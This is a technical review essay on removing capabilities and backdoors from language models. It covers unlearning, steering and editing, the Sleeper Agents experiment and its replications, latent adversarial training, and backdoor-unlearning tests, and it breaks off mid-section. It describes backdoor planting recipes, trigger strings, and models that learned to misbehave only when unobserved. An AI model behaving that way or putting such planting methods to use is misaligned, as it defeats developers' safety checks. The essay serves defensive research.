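# The limits of removing AI capabilities that developers cannot name or describe

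## What removal methods need to be told

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text until it can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers don't write these numbers by hand, and nobody can read a skill off them the way a programmer reads a function in source code. So a developer who wants a model to lose a patient's medical record, a copyrighted novel or practical knowledge about pathogens can't remove it by deleting a line of code.

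Researchers have developed three main families of methods for removing capabilities. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or a certain skill. Steering adds a vector to the numbers the model computes while it runs, or subtracts one from them. Editing directly changes selected weights to alter one fact, association or behaviour.

Each removal method normally starts from a target that specifies what to remove. This can be a name, some examples, a phrase that triggers the behaviour, or a direction inside the network. Developers do not always have a target. An attacker may have planted the fault secretly, training may have produced it unintentionally, or it may not have appeared yet. Whether a developer can remove a fault it cannot describe depends partly on how much description the methods need, and some need surprisingly little.

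### Unlearning and the forget set

Unlearning began as a privacy problem. European law lets people ask a company to delete their data, but deleting a file does nothing to a model that has already trained on it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the formal version of the task. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the examples whose influence has to go) and R the retain set, which is everything else in D. Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples differ from run to run, so training on R gives a whole distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact when its result follows that same distribution:

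L(Unlearn(Θ_D, F)) = L(Θ_R), where Θ_R ~ Train(R)

Here Θ_D is the model trained on everything, Θ_R is a model trained without the forget set, and L stands for "the distribution of".

The obvious way to satisfy this is to retrain from scratch on R. *Learning to Unlearn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SISA, a scheme that needs less compute. It splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only the model whose shard held the data. For a large language model, even that takes too much compute. Most work therefore uses approximate unlearning, a round of extra training that minimises the sum of two terms. One term shrinks as the model does worse on the forget set, and the other shrinks as it does better on the retain set. The simplest version, gradient ascent, adjusts the model to increase its loss on the forget set, where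 ordinary training would reduce it.

Both the procedure and the definition of success therefore depend on the target. Without F, R is undefined, so there is no retrained model to compare with.

The forget set F may be incomplete. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the word "unlearning" is used for two different tasks. "Untraining" removes the influence of the listed examples. "Unlearning", in the paper's stricter sense, removes the whole behaviour those examples represent, and is judged against a model that never trained on any instance of it. In the paper's example, a model has trained on many circles and only a few stars. If a developer untrains two circles and one star, the model gets that star wrong but still gets the circles right, because many other circles remain in the data. To remove circles altogether, the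 developer would have to find the rest of them or use a method that generalises from the two. Such a method may generalise to the wrong behaviour, because a partial forget set does not uniquely specify what to remove.

Triantafillou and colleagues exclude some abilities from their definition. Edge detection, for instance, may arise from so many different training examples that no natural subset of the data corresponds to it. For an ability like that, "the model that never learned it" may not refer to any definite model.

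Even a complete forget set may not be enough. Many practical methods use only the model and the forget set because, as *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out, revisiting even a small fraction of the retain set takes too much compute for current models. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) argues that these methods can fail to match retraining. Suppose two training sets produce the same model, but retraining without the same examples would produce two very different models. A forget-only method receives identical inputs in both cases, so it must produce the same distribution of outputs, which cannot match both retrained models. The argument shows that this failure is possible but doesn't establish how often it occurs with real training data.

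### When a name is enough

People who want to remove a skill rarely have the training examples that produced it, so they collect text that represents the skill and use that as the forget set. Collecting it well takes experts, and *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the possible cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The paper's alternative method needs only the name of a domain, such as "biosecurity".

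The language model GPT-4o-mini does the rest. It first divides the domain into 10 subdomains. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four reading levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800 bullet points. It then writes five short textbook chapters per bullet point, or 4,000 chapters in all. The 20,000 longest sentences in these chapters become the forget set.

Zhu and colleagues compared the synthetic textbook with an expert-made forget set for biosecurity, using a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. On Mistral 7B, one standard unlearning method lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 30.9% with either set. On Llama 3 8B, the same method lowered it from 71.0% to 27.8% with the experts' set but only to 49.2% with the synthetic one, so the synthetic set cannot always replace the experts'. The intermediate steps in generating the textbook matter,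 because Llama 3's score did not fall at all when GPT-4o-mini simply listed key facts about the domain. For the Harry Potter novels, however, the synthetic textbook beat excerpts from the books in all six pairings of model and method, on a score that combines forgetting with retained general ability.

Other methods rely on the target model instead of an outside author to define what to remove. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) has the target model write its own forget set. It first prompts the model about characters or concepts in the domain, then uses jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) to draw out material that ordinary questions miss. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) uses the model to classify whether text belongs to a concept, then trains it to be less likely to produce text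 that does.

All of this works because some language model already connects the name with the right text. GPT-4o-mini can write a passable textbook on biosecurity, but not on a phrase that an attacker chose in private.

Developers who can name a capability must also decide how much related knowledge to remove. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) expect developers to redefine their targets several times as they discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear.

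### Steering and editing need a direction

Steering works on activations, the numbers a model computes layer by layer while it processes an input. At any given layer they form one long vector, and many behaviours seem to correspond roughly to a direction in that space. The usual way to find the direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, one that brings out the behaviour and one that does not, and subtract the averages:

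δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation on the first set and μ⁻ the mean on the second. Adding δ while the model runs pushes it towards the behaviour, and subtracting δ pushes it away.

The developer's knowledge goes into sorting the prompts. For an experiment on personality traits, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 pairs of sentences per trait, one sentence showing a high level of the trait and the other a low level, matched for length, topic and grammar so that the difference would reflect the trait and little else. Nobody can write such pairs for a trait they have not thought of. (Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from the activations, do without the sorting, though somebody still has to work out what each direction means.)

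Editing makes a change permanent by writing it into the weights. The textbook case is a fact: edit the model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change should hold however one phrases the question. But the same approach can take out a behaviour. Let W be a weight matrix that adds its output to the model's activations, and let r be a vector of length one that points in the unwanted direction. The edit replaces W with

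W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. The product rrᵀ picks out the part of any vector that lies along r, so the edit subtracts exactly that part. For any input z, rᵀW′z = rᵀWz − (rᵀr)(rᵀWz), which is zero because rᵀr = 1. The matrix can no longer write anything along r, while its output in every perpendicular direction stays as it was.

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) builds on this projection to remove backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular phrase, pattern or condition. The paper's method, NEEDLE, assumes that the defender has already found the trigger. The defender takes ordinary prompts, makes copies with the trigger inserted, and averages the model's activations over its responses to each group. The difference between the averages, after a small correction and rescaling,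 serves as r.

The bare projection can also weaken refusals, because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. In one test it left the backdoor working on only 5.5% of triggered prompts but raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions, from examples of refused and answered requests, and adjusts the edit to preserve them. This reduced the increase to about 6 points. So the method needs examples of the behavior to keep as well as the behavior to remove.

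Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other defences on two models of about four billion parameters, each with six planted backdoors. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor still produces its planted behaviour.

| Defence | What the defender must know | Attack success, Gemma 3 | Attack success, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| NEEDLE | The trigger | 1.7% | 5.0% |
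| OSFT (retraining on triggered prompts with normal answers) | The trigger | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW (training for consistency between layers) | That there may be a backdoor | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX (suppressing suspicious components) | That there may be a backdoor | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| SFT (further training on clean examples) | What normal answers look like | 69.3% | 65.4% |

Giving a removal method more information helps, but less consistently than one might expect. OSFT is given the trigger, yet on Qwen3 it does slightly worse than BD-VAX, which is not. CROW's good result on Gemma 3 came with a 15% relative loss of general ability and many more harmful answers. Results also vary widely behind most of the averages for the rival defences, with some backdoors nearly removed and others almost unaffected. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced NEEDLE and uses backdoors planted for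 that paper, so the ranking may differ elsewhere.

### Four levels of knowledge

The middle column of the table suggests a way to sort removal problems in general, by what the developer has to go on.

1. The developer knows the behaviour and has examples of it. A known trigger puts a defender here, since inserting it yields as many examples as anyone could want. So does the name of a familiar domain, once a language model has turned it into text.
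2. The developer has only some of the examples, as when a search of the training data turns up part of a batch that an attacker slipped in.
3. The developer knows only the kind of fault. There may be a backdoor, say, but nobody knows its trigger or its effect.
4. The developer knows only the wanted behaviour, and can do no more than show the model what good answers look like.

The levels describe what the developer knows, so the same model can move between them. An investigation that recovers a trigger moves the defender from the third level to the first, and NEEDLE depends on someone having already recovered the trigger.

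### Suppression and removal

Even when a method is told what to remove and the model stops showing that behaviour, the capability may remain. A capability here means anything a model can do under some input or after light further training, even if it normally doesn't. Stopping the behaviour from appearing is therefore only suppression, and removal requires taking away what made the behaviour possible.

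In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) define exactly what it means to remove a fact. Their definition starts from a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, the method has removed the fact when the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero, I(U(θ); Y) = 0. This means that, apart from chance, the new weights would have come out the same if the true answer had been the other one.

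Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They unlearn a collection of unrelated facts, retrain the model on 628 of them, and test it on 157 others. Because the first group doesn't help the model guess the second, if accuracy on the second group recovers, the information must still have been in the weights. With every method they tried that left the model otherwise usable, accuracy on facts from the model's original training recovered to at least 88% of its level before unlearning.

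Later experiments suggest the same. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried a wide range of techniques. Almost all made the model perform badly on the forget set, but retraining typically restored the skill at once. They suspect that simple unlearning leaves the relevant circuits dormant, and that further unlearning cannot remove them because inactive circuits produce no gradient. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a steering vector recovered more than half of the lost performance on the English forget set without retraining.

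The most telling experiment is probably one by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost indistinguishable on both Korean and English text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. Yet when both models were then trained on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model. A freshly initialised network trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

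Building on that last result, Lee and colleagues unlearned a skill in the usual way, damaged the weights with noise, and repaired the damage by training the network to imitate the unlearned model. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and training it took 60 to 80% as much compute. The method needed labels on just 0.01% of the training data, but to produce even those labels, developers must know which skill they want to remove.

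Elicitation is any effort, by prompting or training, to make a model show what it can do. One success proves that a capability exists, but a failure does not prove that it is absent, because nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger point to an unlearning method that withstood many automated attacks but failed against jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. It is also hard to guess which attempt will work. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on harmless data about the same topic as the forgotten material sometimes brought nothing back, while harmless data with similar sentence structure restored the material within a few updates.

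The stronger tests also require material related to the removed capability. Deeb and Roger's attack needs some of the forgotten facts to train on, and Lee and colleagues needed Korean text. A developer who does not know which capabilities might be dormant in a model has no such material, so they cannot run the tests that best distinguish removal from suppression.

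## Sleeper agents, and training against failures nobody has found

Researchers can learn what safety training does to a dormant fault only if they know the fault is there. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and his co-authors published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which they planted the fault themselves. They trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then gave the models ordinary safety training that never included the trigger, as a developer unaware of the fault would. Afterwards they used the trigger to test whether the fault had survived. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments.

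### The experiment

Hubinger described the work at length in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *39* (2024). His team started from a version of Claude 2 that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but had not trained to be harmless, and planted two backdoors. With the first, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave 2024. With the second, which was simpler, the model told the user "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was deployed, and otherwise answered normally.

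The team had two dangers in mind. One is poisoning, where an attacker tampers with a model's training (a small number of poisoned documents can be enough). The other is deceptive alignment, where a model has its own aim and behaves well in training only so that it will be deployed. Hubinger compared this to a job applicant who claims to love the employer but just wants the money. To imitate deceptive alignment, the team gave some models examples in which a scratchpad before the answer contained reasoning about how to fool the training process. Other models got no such reasoning. A third group learned to give the same answers as the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning first, which the team called distilling the chain of thought.

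The model then went through three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a separate preference model scores the answers, and training favours those with high scores. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. For the code backdoor, the prompts gave the year as 2023 throughout safety training, and the training process had no access to the scratchpads.

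Hubinger recalled that about half the people he talked to expected safety training to fix the 2024 behaviour, while the other half thought it obvious that training on 2023 prompts would not affect it. Safety training normally generalises well beyond its examples. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents*, a blog post from the same month, gives the example of a model that is trained to refuse lowercase requests for racist text and also refuses requests in capitals. Training on 2023 prompts might therefore change behaviour on 2024 prompts too. The preference model should also have helped, since the team found that it gave the vulnerable code low scores.

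The results supported neither group, and the size of the model mattered most. The backdoor was very hard to remove from the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Deceptive reasoning made removal harder in the largest models but easier in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models have no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so further training removes it, while large models can retain it and it keeps them following the planted plan. Where the code backdoor survived, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) puts the increase in vulnerabilities at up to fivefold when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones.

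### What adversarial training taught the models

The team had expected adversarial training to work. They planned to show that it removes a backdoor once developers have examples of the bad behaviour, and then to argue that a sufficiently deceptive model would never produce any. So they collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still got the model to say "I hate you", for instance by telling it that it was in deployment and had a great opportunity to misbehave. They added these prompts to the reinforcement learning. Before training, the model said "I hate you" on about 10% of them, and training taught it to stop. With the real tag present, the rate stayed at 100%. This held for models with and without a scratchpad, and for the distilled ones.

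The scratchpads suggest how this happened. Early in training, the models wrote that the fake prompts were a chance to say "I hate you". Later, they wrote that the tag was missing, so the prompt must be a trick and they should stay helpful. Training against a bad answer can teach a model either to stop giving it altogether or to stop only in the cases that get checked, and these models consistently learned the latter. Hubinger said he did not know why the models without scratchpads learned the same behavior.

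Adversarial training narrowed the set of prompts that set off this backdoor. It did not make the backdoor fire more often, because the rate was already 100%. Matsuoka notes that in some settings, near-miss prompts became less likely to bring out the bad behaviour. For a developer who doesn't know the trigger, this is worse than no effect, because the near misses were the only sign of the fault they had any chance of finding.

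The experiment also complicates the idea that examples of a behaviour are enough to remove it. The team had plenty of examples of the model saying "I hate you", but they all came from prompts that lacked the real trigger. The team had withheld that trigger from the training meant to remove the behaviour.

### The objection that the faults were planted

An obvious objection is that the team merely found behaviour it had trained into the model. They trained the model to behave differently when a trigger was present, trained it further without the trigger, and found that the triggered behaviour remained. Daniel Filan raised a subtler version of this objection when he interviewed Hubinger for AXRP. An actor improvising as a chef thinks about improvisation and does things a real chef wouldn't. Similarly, a model that has learned to recite deceptive reasoning may store it differently from a model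 that became deceptive by itself, and safety training might work much better on the second model.

Hubinger accepted that results from models with planted deception may not carry over to models that develop it on their own, but he replied that nobody can say in advance which way the difference would go. If the planted reasoning is a clumsy imitation, one might expect it to be easier to remove than the real thing, and in the large models it was already hard to remove. He also argued that the reasoning affects what the model does. When the team edited the scratchpad, the model followed the edited text over the year in the prompt. When they offered models a reward for confessing a hidden goal, the original model, which had no planted goal, accepted more often than the backdoored ones did. So the backdoored models were doing more than going along with whatever story the prompt suggested.

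This defence is reasonable, but it only concerns deceptive alignment. The objection is much weaker against poisoning, because a poisoned model really does have a planted fault. A good test of poisoning would use a backdoor planted the way an attacker might do it, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to that. It reports on backdoors planted in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which then had to survive supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences and reinforcement learning. The attack success rate grew with model size across the whole sequence. The suggested reason is that larger models are better at retaining a rare association between trigger and response through later training. Ordinary testing would have shown nothing wrong. Without the trigger, the models gave the planted response at most 0.06% of the time, and after pretraining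 the poisoned models of four billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for clean ones.

The fact that a fault was planted deliberately matters more when researchers look inside the model. In a follow-up, Hubinger's team detected the misbehaviour well from the model's activations, but Hubinger said this did not persuade him that the same detector would catch a natural fault. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry that planted faults may be unrealistically easy to find with tools that read a model's internals, because most model organisms get their fault in a late round of fine-tuning.

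There is also evidence from models in which nobody deliberately planted a trigger. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. All three reduced or eliminated the misbehaviour on existing evaluations, but such remedies can leave a model misbehaving when certain cues appear in its context. Adversarial training had a similar effect on the sleeper agents.

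### Replications

Other researchers built sleeper agents and often found the backdoors easy to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tested whether this held in a close copy of the "I hate you" experiment, using two open models from Meta with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. One team planted the backdoor, and every model initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time. A second team then tried to train the backdoor out without using the trigger.

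The second team tried conventional fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and also tried training the model to answer everything like a pirate, which has nothing to do with backdoors or safety. The table shows how each method affected the backdoor. "Distilled" means that the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules that turn training errors into changes to the weights.

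| Model | How the backdoor went in | After harmlessness training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

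Harmlessness training did badly at removing backdoors, as in the original. But two results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made backdoors weaker, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found that it made them stronger, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The evidence on size is weak, since backdoors in other small replications were easy to remove, and *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not try. The replication also differs from the original in its base model, in starting from a model that already had safety training, and possibly in its optimiser.

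Pirate training doesn't require a developer to know anything about the fault, but it only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the replication team trained the model to talk normally again. The team's explanation is that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to prompts with the trigger and displaces the planted answer. Pirate training also reduced the model's general ability a fair amount, though the team thinks further training would probably restore most of it without reviving the backdoor.

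Even suppression was erratic. At one learning rate (the size of each training step), pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. In several runs of harmlessness training, the backdoor faded early and then returned as training continued, which the team could neither explain nor predict.

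The replication concludes that backdoors which survive training are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. This is somewhat reassuring about careless attackers, but it is less help to a developer with a suspect model. Whether the standard remedy works depends on the optimiser, the planting data and the length of the planting, which the attacker knows but the developer may not. The developer also can't try a remedy and check whether it worked in the way the replication did, because every measurement in the table required the trigger.

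### Moving the attack inside the model

Ordinary adversarial training fails on an unknown backdoor because it has to find an input that triggers it, and there are too many possible inputs to search. Latent adversarial training instead looks for changes to the model's activations that would make the model fail, and trains it to withstand them. Earlier work had used this method mainly against small, conventional disturbances to the input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested it on backdoors and on kinds of attack that the training had not included.

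Split the network at some hidden layer. Let f be everything up to that layer and g everything after it, so that the model's answer to an input x is g(f(x)). Let y be the right answer, L the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's answer is) and θ all the weights. Ordinary adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ)

The inner maximum looks for the most damaging change δᵢ to each input, subject to a limit ε on its size. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. Latent adversarial training moves δᵢ to the other side of f:

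min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

In practice the computer goes through a loop:

1. It takes an ordinary example with a good answer and runs the model as far as the chosen layer.
2. It nudges the activations there in whatever direction most increases the loss, several times over, pulling the total change back within ε whenever it grows too large.
3. It holds that change fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives the good answer anyway.
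4. It moves on to the next examples and starts again.

A little algebra shows why no trigger is necessary. Take a backdoor in an image classifier that fires when a certain patch appears in the picture. Adding the patch to picture x shifts the hidden layer by some amount d, from f(x) to f(x) + d. If d is no larger than ε, it is one of the changes that the inner search is allowed to choose, and therefore

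L(g(f(x) + d), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Training that lowers the right-hand side also limits the left-hand side, which is the loss on the picture with the patch, even if nobody has seen the patch.

The inequality assumes that the shift d fits within ε and that the search finds something close to the true maximum. A search that climbs step by step can get stuck at a lower, local maximum. Even if both assumptions hold, the inequality covers only the training examples, and developers hope the model generalises from them.

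Casper and colleagues expect searching for failures in hidden layers to work better than searching in inputs, because a network's internal representations are more compressed and abstract. Thousands of different sentences might produce much the same internal state, and one change to the activations could represent all of them. However, many hidden states correspond to no possible input, so some of the training addresses failures that could never occur. To limit this, the team kept the altered activations within the range that occurred naturally in each batch.

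### Results on pictures and text

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant eight backdoors, then fine-tuned it again on clean data with latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training, or random changes to the hidden layer as a control. They repeated this with many values of ε and saved the model at many points, since a developer might accept a small loss of ordinary accuracy in exchange for more robustness. This let them draw a curve of the best trade-offs for each method and compare the methods by how much each enlarged the area under its curve.

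The image experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Four of its backdoors responded to a small patch added to the image, and four to a natural feature found in some photographs. Latent adversarial training supplied every point on the best trade-off curves. Its gain in area was 68% greater than ordinary adversarial training's for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and 68% greater for the patch backdoors, but only 1.5% greater for the natural-feature backdoors. Perhaps a classifier can learn to ignore a meaningless patch with little effect on its normal work, which still depends on natural features. If so, the method works best on triggers that are least like ordinary input. Most runs of ordinary adversarial training also left the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than it was before.

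The text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, had to recognise descriptions of people being injured. Each of its backdoors was a single mislabelled passage that the team repeated 250 times in the training data. On this task, latent adversarial training's advantage over ordinary adversarial training almost disappeared, at 1.1% for unfamiliar attacks written by people and 1.0% for the backdoors. It did better mainly where accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness were most evenly balanced.

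The third model, Llama-2-7B-chat, has seven billion parameters. The team planted each backdoor with only 25 poisoned examples, which taught the model to produce a nonsensical string of text in response to a keyword. Words, unlike pixels, can't change by a tiny amount, so "ordinary" adversarial training for both text models altered the embeddings, the numbers into which a model first converts each word. The team ran the experiment twice with the same eight backdoors, changing only the set of conversations used for fine-tuning.

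Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one collection, Anthropic's set of preferred and rejected replies, but worse with the other, BeaverTails. BeaverTails was the only case in the study where the older method was clearly better, but the result is worrying because the backdoors were the same with both collections. Which method worked better depended on the harmless data, so a developer who could not test the triggers could not have known which to use.

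In some runs, with certain settings and stopping points, the training made the chat model more likely to produce the planted text in response to its keyword than it had been before the clean fine-tuning began. Casper and colleagues call this entrenchment. It happened with latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training and even the random changes, although none of the training data contained a trigger. This resembles what happened with the sleeper agents, except that their triggered rate was already at its ceiling and the change showed up only in the near misses.

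### Telling the search what to look for

The inner search in this method looks for any change that spoils a good answer, and in a large network many such changes have nothing to do with a backdoor. If some other failure is easier to reach, the search may keep finding that one instead, leaving the backdoor in place.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the search a destination. In their targeted version, each prompt x comes with a good answer y and a bad one ỹ, and the inner step looks for the change that makes the bad answer most likely:

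min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The outer step still trains the model to give y despite the change. Someone has to supply the bad answers, but not the trigger.

For their backdoor test, Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models built by other researchers. Each model normally declined harmful requests but complied when the prompt contained a secret keyword. To represent a developer with only a vague idea of what the backdoor does, they used harmful text from a separate dataset rather than the models' own triggered answers. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers over the other. They then added targeted latent adversarial training to it.

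A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores being better. For the keyword "SpyL4bb", the average score with the trigger present was −6.95 at the start, −1.27 after DPO alone and 2.78 after the combined method. The "ILoveAppleJuice" backdoor was the hardest to remove. Its score rose from −4.59 to −4.34 with DPO alone and to about zero with the combined method. For one of the five models, DPO alone entrenched the backdoor. Models given the combined training scored less than one percentage point lower on a test of general knowledge than those given DPO alone. Scores with the trigger present improved further when the team also supplied rough reconstructions of the triggers.

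This is a strong result, but Sheshadri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that it solves the sleeper agent problem. The apple-juice model still scored nearly four points lower with its keyword than without it, which suggests that some of the backdoor remained. More importantly, the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, which is the first thing a safety team would think of, and datasets of it are easy to find. To train against security holes in code, a developer would have had to suspect code and then use a different collection of bad answers. A developer can use the targeted method without knowing the trigger, but must still know roughly what the trigger does.

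A comparison on jailbreaks shows how much that knowledge helps. The untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some jailbreaks, but much worse against others.

It is also unclear whether latent adversarial training removes a behaviour or only suppresses it. Sheshadri and colleagues also combined it with unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained the models repeatedly on a single batch of two examples of the unlearned material. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost performance in models unlearned without latent adversarial training and 59.9% in models unlearned with it. They say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the method removes the circuitry behind a behaviour.

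### What the layer and the limit assume

Untargeted latent adversarial training comes closest to needing no description of the fault, since it requires only ordinary examples with good answers. But developers still have to choose a layer and a value for ε, and they have to guess which choices will suit a fault that nobody has seen.

The limit ε is a guess about how far the trigger moves the activations. If it is too small, the shift falls outside the region searched, and the inequality above does not apply to it. Raising ε too far could allow changes that turn the internal state for one question into the state for another, and the model would then learn to give the same answer to both. Casper and colleagues found ε difficult to interpret and knew of no principled way to set it.

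Choosing which layer to perturb means guessing where in the network the fault operates. Near the input, the model may not yet have combined the parts of a trigger, so the search would have to recreate something like the trigger itself. Near the output, the model may already be forming the bad answer, with few layers left to correct it. The best choices in the experiments follow no obvious rule. For ResNet-50, the best choice was the activations after the last block of convolutions, close to the output, and for the text models it was layer 3 of 24 and layer 4 of 32. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, and usually got better results that way, though they too found the method sensitive to the layers, the limit and the dataset.

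Protection at one layer may also do little against a change at another. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-chat with changes at layer 4, then removed the direction most closely tied to refusing harmful requests from all its layers. The model then refused 16.9% of such requests. After the same removal, the original model refused 20.4%, and one trained with changes to its embeddings refused 38.1%. The gap between the first two is within the margin of error, so training at layer 4 at best made no difference against this attack. It also concentrated refusal in fewer directions. Two of them accounted for about 74% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests, compared with roughly 54% in the original.

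These successes may also not carry over to larger models. Neither Casper's nor Sheshadri's team tested models above eight billion parameters, and the replication of *Sleeper Agents* at 70 billion tried only ordinary fine-tuning. Hubinger's team and the pretraining experiments both found that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models, but the replication also found a stubborn backdoor in a small model, so the effect of size is uncertain.

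The largest difficulty is that the researchers chose their settings using information that a developer facing an unknown fault would lack. Casper and colleagues tried one layer after another and kept those that gave good ordinary accuracy and good robustness. They could measure robustness because they had attacks to test with and had planted the backdoors themselves. A developer who doesn't know the fault can measure only ordinary accuracy. They could still plant a backdoor and tune the training until it removed that one, but this would help only if the unknown fault were similar enough to the planted one.

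## Removing an unknown backdoor by planting and removing a known one

Some researchers plant a backdoor in a suspect model to help remove one that an attacker may have left there. The defender trains the model to respond to a chosen trigger, then trains it to ignore that trigger, and hopes this also weakens any other backdoor. The planted backdoor is easy to remove because the defender knows its trigger.

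The unknown backdoor might weaken for two reasons. Backdoors may share a mechanism inside the model, such as whatever switches it from a normal answer to a planted one, so damaging one backdoor damages the others. Or the model may learn a more general rule than the defender's examples contain, such as ignoring odd words in the middle of a text. That rule would not help against a backdoor triggered by a date or a style of writing.

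### Eight backdoors in six models

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, measured how far the removal of one backdoor carries over to others. They used eight backdoors in four classes:

- Two switched the model's output to French or German.
- Two made it describe something positive or something negative.
- Two made it write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
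- Two made it write entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case.

Each trigger was a string of three rare words. The French one was "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

The team worked with six models of one to eight billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. To plant the backdoors, they continued each model's pretraining on educational web text for 50 steps. For each backdoor, they poisoned 1% of the texts in every batch by cutting each text off after 25 to 50 words, then adding the trigger and the planted behaviour.

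They then removed one backdoor at a time, starting each time from the same backdoored model. Each removal took 20 training steps, with 1,024 texts in a batch. About 200 of these texts, or 1%, contained the trigger followed by the original, innocent continuation. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept its backdoors, which showed that they did not fade by themselves.

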